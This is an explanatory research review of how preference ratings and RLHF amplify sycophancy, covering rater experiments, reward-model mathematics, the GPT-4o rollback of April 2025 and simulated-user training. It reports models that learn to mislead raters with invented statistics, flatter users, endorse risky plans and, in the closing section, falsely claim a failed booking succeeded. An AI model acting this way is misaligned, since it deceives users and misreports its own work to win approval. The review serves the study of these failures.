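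All the raters were independent and had stated no belief of their own, so they could not have chosen a response because it agreed with something they had said. The result therefore shows that people can choose unwarranted agreement without being flattered, but it doesn't show why. The raters may have shared the misconception, or they may have been unable to tell whether it was true. Both explanations predict the decline, because difficult misconceptions are harder to recognise as false and are probably more widely believed. Asking each rater beforehand whether the claim was true would have distinguished between the two explanations.

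Two features of the design make the decline hard to interpret. First, the difficulty levels come from Claude 2's estimates, which are only a rough guide to what people find difficult. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. Second, the researchers warn that some items on their list may be true. These items are most likely to be in the hardest levels, so workers who chose the agreeing answer there may sometimes have been right.

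Raters can also approve wrong answers when the user has expressed no view. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's work from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

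The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built on Arena votes and once with one built on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs. In all three cases, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved, before | After |
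|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, and even the faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. The participants tried just as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

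This result is about persuasion rather than validation, since nobody in the experiment had stated a belief that the model could agree with. But it suggests how the two can combine. A rater who cannot find the error in an answer has to rely on how convincing it looks, and a wrong answer has a further advantage if it also matches the user's belief.

The experiment is also old for this field. Its models had about 7 billion parameters and often failed at tasks that current models do easily. Better models make fewer mistakes for raters to miss, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. More recent work studies how stable the ratings are rather than how convincing the answers are.

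### Taking the user's side

Some raters may recognise the better answer and still choose the more agreeable one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that a rater may favour an answer because it is more supportive or saves the user from embarrassment, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief.

Rating instructions can encourage raters to pick the agreeable answer. Telling raters to judge an answer as the user would makes sense for matters of taste, since a rater's liking for beef shouldn't affect how they rate a recipe for a vegetarian. But the instruction is ambiguous for matters of fact. The user who believes the brain myth would probably enjoy the warm answer more at first, but might prefer the correction after learning that the myth is false. A rater who chooses the warm answer because they were thinking of the user's first reaction has followed the instruction correctly,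 so the bias comes from the instruction.

A vaguer instruction leaves the decision to the rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The second person will keep choosing supportive answers, so asking them to rate the same pair again won't reveal a problem. Researchers would have to ask raters what they think "helpful" means, or compare how different groups use it.

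There is little direct evidence on how common this is. The experiment on misconceptions suggests that it is not a strong influence on factual questions, because the workers were asked only which response was "better" and still usually chose the correction. They might be gentler with a user who is grieving or ashamed. Arena's votes on personal conflicts don't show whether this is so, because the voters are the users themselves.

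### The person who asked and a stranger

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also conjectures that training on first-party ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on independent ratings. This is because a first-party rater who states a misconception in a prompt usually believes it, while an independent rater believes it only some of the time.

Suppose people who believe a myth choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and people who don't believe it choose it 30% of the time. First-party raters all believe the myth, so agreement wins 70% of their comparisons. If 10% of independent raters believe it, agreement wins only 34% of theirs (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30%). That rises to 46% if 40% believe it, and to 66% if 90% do, at which point using independent raters makes almost no difference. Independent rating should therefore help more with unusual mistakes than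 with common ones.

Enjoying validation should widen the gap, since flattery generally works better on the person flattered than on an onlooker. But the gap could narrow if independent raters side with the user out of kindness, or if first-party raters welcome correction more when they have to act on the answer.

First-party raters also know things that strangers don't. If a user complains that his boss yelled at him and the assistant suggests he misread the situation, he may reject that answer because he was there and knows it is wrong. So if first-party raters prefer agreeable answers more strongly than strangers do, the difference would not be entirely bias.

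The existing evidence is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it. The crowdworkers who produced hh-rlhf and the voters on Arena were first-party raters, and both groups leaned slightly towards unwarranted agreement. The independent raters in the misconception experiment mostly chose corrections, but the prompts, answers and instructions were also different.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people who hadn't written the prompts judge pairs from hh-rlhf. They agreed with the original choices only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 63% for Anthropic's own researchers. The low agreement is consistent with first-party and independent raters having different preferences, but it doesn't show whether the original workers were more likely to favour agreeable answers. Much of the disagreement could also be chance.

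The paper that proposes the conjecture does not test it, and a direct test may not exist yet. One possible test would give the same pairs of answers to different people. Participants would first rate their confidence in a list of true and false claims. Each would then write a prompt asserting one claim they believed, and the researchers would prepare an agreeing and a correcting answer of similar length, tone and detail. The table shows who would judge each pair when the claim is false.

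| Rater | Prompt | Possible reasons for choosing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Original | Enjoyment, shared mistake, cannot tell, siding with the user |
| A stranger who believes the claim | Original | Shared mistake, cannot tell, siding with the user |
| A stranger who does not believe it | Original | Cannot tell, siding with the user |
| A stranger who does not believe it | A neutral question that states no view | Cannot tell |

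Each row removes one reason, so the drop from one row to the next estimates how much that reason contributes. The estimate for enjoyment would be the least exact, because authors may also be more attached to a claim than strangers who believe it. The true claims would show whether independent raters are better at recognising mistakes or just more willing to contradict people. Half of the strangers could be told to judge accuracy and the other half to judge as the user would.

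To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, such as 60% against 50%, at the usual significance threshold, a study would need about 390 judgements per group. A 5-point difference would take about 1,560. To test the conjecture's claim about training, the researchers could train one reward model on the authors' choices and another on those of ordinary independent raters, and compare the two models' scores on new mixed pairs.

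### Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

All four explanations assume that a rating reflects something the rater thinks. Three papers from 2026 question this. Two are about unstable or mistaken ratings in general, and only the third is about validation.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for AI responses, 136 of 683 such pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers think the first person had no real preference, while the second could see the answer as balanced one time and evasive another.

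The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

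That bias isn't a preference for validation, because the annotators were judging how dangerous a request was, not whether an answer agreed with anyone. The cause may also be fairly mechanical. Careless annotators scatter their ratings across the scale, and on a prompt that careful annotators rate near 100, almost any scatter lowers the average.

If ratings of agreeing and correcting answers are equally unstable, the instability would make a preference for agreement look weaker than it is, as random errors by an AI judge do.

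Wu studied a kind of unreliability that psychologists call choice blindness. Participants read two AI responses side by side, chose the better one and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, presented as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

Many participants later defended the response they had rejected. One participant, comparing answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate. Explanations like this were as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

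Wu's result limits what developers can learn by asking raters for their reasons. A rater who picked the warm answer about brains because it was pleasant to read may sincerely say that it was better informed. But the original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. People may have had a good reason for choosing a response and then forgotten which response they chose, particularly since the explanation page showed only one of the two. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

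The experiment did not look at whether answers agreed with the user, so it is evidence about unreliable ratings and not about validation. The same is true of Wu's tests of how wrong labels affect a reward model, in which he reversed some of the choices in hh-rlhf at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. As he reversed more labels, the model relied more on length, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. Noise can therefore push a reward model towards superficial features, possibly including agreement, but Wu reports this effect only for length.

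*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who spend long periods reading distressing material, under pressure and with little support, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper predicts that this preference grows with the amount of such material a rater has seen and is strongest on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss.

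Collecting more ratings would not average out this bias, because raters share it. If raters make a fraction f of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall rate of choosing that answer rises by f × δ. With 20% of choices made under strain and a shift of 15 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 3 percentage points. Raters who work for the same contractor under the same conditions may also make similar errors. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

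These numbers are all illustrations, because the paper contains no ratings. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive posts, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Swann and colleagues lend the idea some support with their finding that people with a low opinion of themselves prefer praise when rushed. Testing the idea properly would require records of what each rater had read, for how long and in what order, which only the companies and their contractors have.

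## How does a small tilt in the ratings grow during training?

When only one of the two responses in an Arena pair showed unwarranted agreement, that response won about 55% of the time. Training can turn a small advantage like this, shared by all agreeing responses, into a large change in behaviour because it pushes a model towards whatever scores highest. The preference would do little harm if training merely copied the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out mathematically when training amplifies a preference in this way.

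### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links pairwise choices to scores. Let x be the prompt, y and y′ two responses to it, and r(x, y) the reward, or score, of response y. The formula is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same function as in the regression on Anthropic's data. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing.

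Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. With enough data, the difference between two scores approaches the log-odds of the raters' choice:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose raters choose the answer that endorses the 10% brain myth in 55% of mixed pairs. The agreeing answer then scores ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20 points more than the correction, a difference called the reward gap.

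Real answers vary in quality, so some agreeing answers beat a given correction more often than others do. The researchers therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B(x), which averages over mixed pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. Both responses come from the model as it was before this stage of training (the starting model). B(x) is the average of the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, each log-odds is the difference between the two responses' scores, so B(x) equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses, which is the reward gap.

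Only mixed pairs count here, because a comparison between two agreeing answers cannot teach the reward model whether agreement beats correction.

### From scores to behaviour

RLHF looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model. Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the starting model writes response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the same probability for the model in training. The goal is to maximise

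average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty for moving away small, so training can chase reward harder. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z.

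Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), which is larger when the response's reward r is higher. Dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model endorses the brain myth 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that all endorsements earn the same reward, as do all corrections. The odds of agreement start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by e^(0.20β), or (0.55 / 0.45)^β. At a strength (β) of 1, it multiplies them once by the raters' own odds of 55 to 45. At a strength of 5, it multiplies them by that ratio five times, a factor of about 2.73. This raises the odds to 1.17, so the model agrees 54% of the time.

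The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Mixed pairs won by agreement | Reward gap | Agreement before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 30% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

Raters who favour agreement by 55 to 45 can therefore produce a model that endorses the myth three times out of four. The fourth row shows that the same process works in the other direction, since training nearly eliminates agreement with the myth when raters slightly favour corrections.

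These strengths do not correspond to any fixed number of training steps, and the effect of a given strength depends on the scale of the rewards. When the researchers applied the formula to scores from real reward models, they used β values from 1 to 100.

The result also holds when rewards vary within each group. Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, so that the average of g is the agreement rate. Then

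agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight e^(βr) than corrections. In the brain example at strength 5, the average weights are 2.73 for agreeing responses and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.73 − 1) ≈ 0.36 and Z is 0.3 × 2.73 + 0.7 ≈ 1.52, so agreement rises by about 0.36 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24, from 30% to 54%. Comparing the weights also gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would cancel the rise.

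When the pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap,

where p is the agreement rate before training. For the brain example at strength 1, this predicts a rise of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 from the exact formula. It also gives the paper's mean-gap condition: under weak enough training, agreement on a prompt rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Since the reward gap equals B(x) when the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the raters' average lean on mixed pairs determines the direction in which the model first moves.

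### Keeping the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the assistant, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). If every agreeing answer about brains scores 0.20 points more than every correction, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four responses are corrections. If each response has a 70% chance of being a correction, that happens 24% of the time (0.7^4), so best-of-4 returns agreement 76% of the time. A gap of 0.01 would give the same result, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

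Best-of-4 has a much smaller effect when rewards also vary within each group, since some corrections are clear and well written and some agreeing answers ramble. Suppose the rewards in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages still differ by 0.20. The two groups overlap almost completely, so a good correction often beats the agreeing answers it competes with. Best-of-4 then raises agreement from 30% to only about 34%.

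The paper's general formula for best-of-N is

change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. With N = 4, a response in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.5³, or about 0.13, while one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.73. As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the top of the ranking, and what matters is which kind of response is more common there.

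The exponential formula is less sensitive to this kind of variation. If the rewards in both groups have the same spread and differ only by a shift of 0.20, the spread increases both average weights by the same factor, so the odds of agreement still change by a factor of e^(0.20β).

### When the lean does not grow

The reward gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons with corrections. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers about brains sound sensible and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of these comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the sensible answers and −4.60 for the absurd one, and their weighted average is −0.09. The absurd answer scores low enough to pull the average for agreeing answers below the average for corrections.

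This exception offers little protection in practice, because training soon makes the absurd answers rare and leaves the persuasive ones. The mean-gap condition describes only the first small step of training. With the same numbers, agreement falls very slightly at strengths below about 0.1, then rises from 30% to 37% at strength 1 and to 75% at strength 5.

Rare answers with very high rewards can also reverse the shift towards agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are so good that they score 3. The average correction scores 0.15, and at strength 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At strength 2, the excellent corrections become much more common and agreement falls to 13%. A reward model that gives outstanding corrections very high scores can therefore reduce sycophancy even if it scores agreement higher on average. Similarly, a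 few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

Another difficulty is that people's choices may not fit a single score per response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by even more, and real preferences can break this rule. The researchers constructed an example with four responses in which B(x) is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also proved a limit on how far the two can diverge:

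reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting win rates on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the win rates lie between 20% and 80%, a lean of 0.20 guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below about 3.2 percentage points. A large lean would still produce a positive gap if the reward model fit poorly, but a lean as small as those in the feedback datasets might not.

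A model that rarely agrees with the myth before training also changes little. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.21 when the model starts at 30% agreement and only about 0.01 when it starts at 1%. The odds of agreement grow by the same factor in both cases, but strength 5 takes the second model only from 1% to 2.7%. At strength 20, though, the same model would agree 36% of the time. Moderate training should therefore do the most harm where a model is unsure of the facts or inclined to defer to the user.

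All these formulas assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that can represent any pattern, and training that reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so a habit that earns reward on one topic can spread to another.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

The researchers measured how often the reward gap is positive in three small public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took prompts from tests that Sharma and colleagues had built from factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user objected to the assistant's first answer and asked, "Are you sure?"

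For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The supportive responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

So these reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. That does not support a general bias towards agreement, but on many prompts training would still push the model towards a user's mistake. The share of such prompts is uncertain, because the two instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their stance, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts were also poor tests of accuracy, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

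Next they tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how agreement changes under optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then used best-of-N on responses from a different model. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with positive gaps and fell on those with negative gaps, as predicted.

This test is fairly easy to pass, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning responses. But it does show that a gap measured on responses that one model wrote under special instructions carries over to responses that another model wrote without them.

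The researchers also compared that second model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the general worry about RLHF, but it doesn't obviously fit the measured gaps, most of which were negative. The positive gaps may have had a larger effect, or the reward used to train this version may have favored agreement more.

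### The Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They gave it the same misconceptions that they showed to crowdworkers, with the same agreeing answers and the same corrections with explanations. They also added corrections, written by people, that only told the user the claim was wrong.

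The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement. The researchers selected the agreeing answers for persuasiveness, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail and polish. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, though some of the hardest items may be true. Together, the results suggest that explaining a correction makes a large difference to its score.

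The researchers then used the reward model to select responses and train a language model, and measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated belief. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, without correcting it.

Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. Mimicry sycophancy therefore fell in one experiment and rose in the other, even though both used the same reward model. Under the covariance formula, this can happen because the result depends on the starting model's responses as well as the rewards. The two experiments had different starting models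 and used the scores differently. One therefore can't predict the effect of training from a reward model alone.

In another test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception and used the reward model to select one. This made the responses more truthful overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always selected a truthful response if there was one. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though at least one truthful response was available.

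When the researchers added an opening exchange to the reward model's input, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The reward model evidently had some ability to recognise more truthful responses but gave truthfulness too little weight by default.

### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since Claude 2. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem remains in five public models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. Then they added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the reward model favored the answer that matched it.

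| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Each reward model had already picked the right answer to these questions, so ignorance can't explain the errors in the first column. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model at the time, still favored the user's mistake on nearly a third of them, so a good overall ranking does not rule out the bias.

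Any suggestion seems to have disrupted the DeBERTa model's choice of answer, since it abandoned the right answer about 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with users who were right and agreed with more than half of those who were wrong, which looks much more like a real preference for agreement.

Flattery in the wording may bring a smaller advantage. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a model make a response to each one more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, four reward models preferred it at a similar rate, and AI judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

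On average, these reward models did not exaggerate people's preference for flattery, although they often disagreed with people about individual pairs. The rewritten responses could be gushing, and people tend to dislike flattery that they notice. The figure for AI judges was much higher, so replacing human raters with AI may not remove the bias.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related problem in new data that contained no human ratings. A model called Gemma judged responses using Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to those judgements gave sycophancy a positive weight.

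### Does agreement actually rise?

A reward model's bias matters only if optimisation carries it into the assistant's behaviour. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with UltraRM, an open reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences. They asked an assistant for feedback on 300 poems, saying in some prompts that they liked the poem and in others that they disliked it. They then used UltraRM to choose among up to 32 responses. The more responses it had to choose from, the more the feedback followed the user's opinion.

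Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked the change during reinforcement learning in which AI judges supplied the rewards. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model under a grading guide that emphasised it and another under a guide that emphasised its opposite. The guide for social harmony, for example, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

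After 10 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values showed unwarranted agreement 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the models trained to emphasise the values showed more unwarranted agreement in all 20 comparisons.

This directly shows a lean growing during training, but the growth was modest. The models in the first group ended with a rate of 39.9%, two points above the 37.9% of a model trained under a neutral judge. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

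*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against a large role for this stage of training. It tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table compares each model after it learned to imitate good answers and after it learned from preferences. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it sides with a user's opinion, and the third how much it protects the user's self-image.

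| Test and model | After imitation | After preference training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning answers, SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| Abandoning answers, OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| Abandoning answers, Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| Self-image, SmolLM3 | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
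| Self-image, OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| Self-image, Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

This result is consistent with the mathematics. Training can only amplify or reduce what the starting model already does, and a model that sides with users 92% of the time has little room to do so more often. But that limit doesn't explain the falls, or the small changes on the first test, where the models started between 51% and 61%. In those cases, the preferences probably leaned only slightly towards agreement, or rewarded accuracy enough to offset that lean.

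The choice of test also matters, because a test that most models fail before preference training can hide an increase that a gentler test would show. Blank and colleagues used simpler objections and found a 20-point rise after training on OLMo 3's preference data. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations, and the model gave in 60% of the time even before preference training.

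This test also doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings. AI systems produced the preferences for OLMo 3, and all three models learned directly from preference pairs, without the separate reward model that RLHF uses. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training. It occurred in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, so a rating bias cannot have caused it directly.

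Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did, which is consistent with a lean towards agreement. But the imitation data activated the pattern about as strongly overall as the preference data did, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples.

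Much of that imitation data came from larger commercial models that had learned from human preferences, so human ratings may have influenced the smaller models indirectly. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that a Stanford dataset of human preferences activated the pattern less than either kind of training data. This is only weak evidence against an indirect influence, because the check measured the text in one dataset, not what the commercial models learned from ratings.

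## What has happened when systems were trained on their users' approval?

Chatbot users often rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they have acted on it, and the experiments on satisfaction suggest that such ratings should favour validation. In 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training ChatGPT and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

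OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

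OpenAI first said, on 29 April, that it had been trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had relied too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it added that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

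An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores unwarranted agreement 0.30 points below correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.20 points above. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the combined reward gap is −0.10, so training discourages unwarranted agreement. Cutting the main signal's weight to 45% changes the gap to −0.025, and a second cut of the same size, to 30%, changes it to +0.05. Either change alone would pass a test for sycophancy, but together they make training encourage unwarranted agreement.

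### What the tests showed

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The automated evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test could not have provided much protection against flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. If users' approval favours flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test.

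Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over these impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that users' approval in a short test can support releasing a model that its developer considers unacceptable a few days later. But OpenAI has not published the comparison needed to show that the thumbs data made the model sycophantic, which would require a version trained with every change except the new signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The A/B test also covered the whole update, so the users who liked it may have liked something other than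 the flattery.

User feedback also helped reveal the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend. A few days of use by hundreds of millions of people gave a different result from a small test, so the episode is poor evidence that users always want flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, a choice of personalities, and fuller release notes that list known limitations. Most of these changes concern how OpenAI checks a finished model. The main change to the ratings themselves was a plan to weigh users' long-term satisfaction much more heavily. This may help less than it appears to, because in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people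 who used the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user approval without the other changes that complicate the GPT-4o case. They used simulated users because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful model to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

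The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, they trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from ratings of single answers and doesn't need pairs to compare.

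In the 128,000 opening prompts, users talked about a personal problem as they might with a therapist, tried to book something through a tool that returned an error, asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. In the first experiments, the researchers assumed that a bad answer could win any simulated user's approval.

Within a few rounds, the assistant encouraged plans it had previously advised against. In the booking task, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it. It already agreed with users often on political questions, and training made it agree more, even with extreme views.

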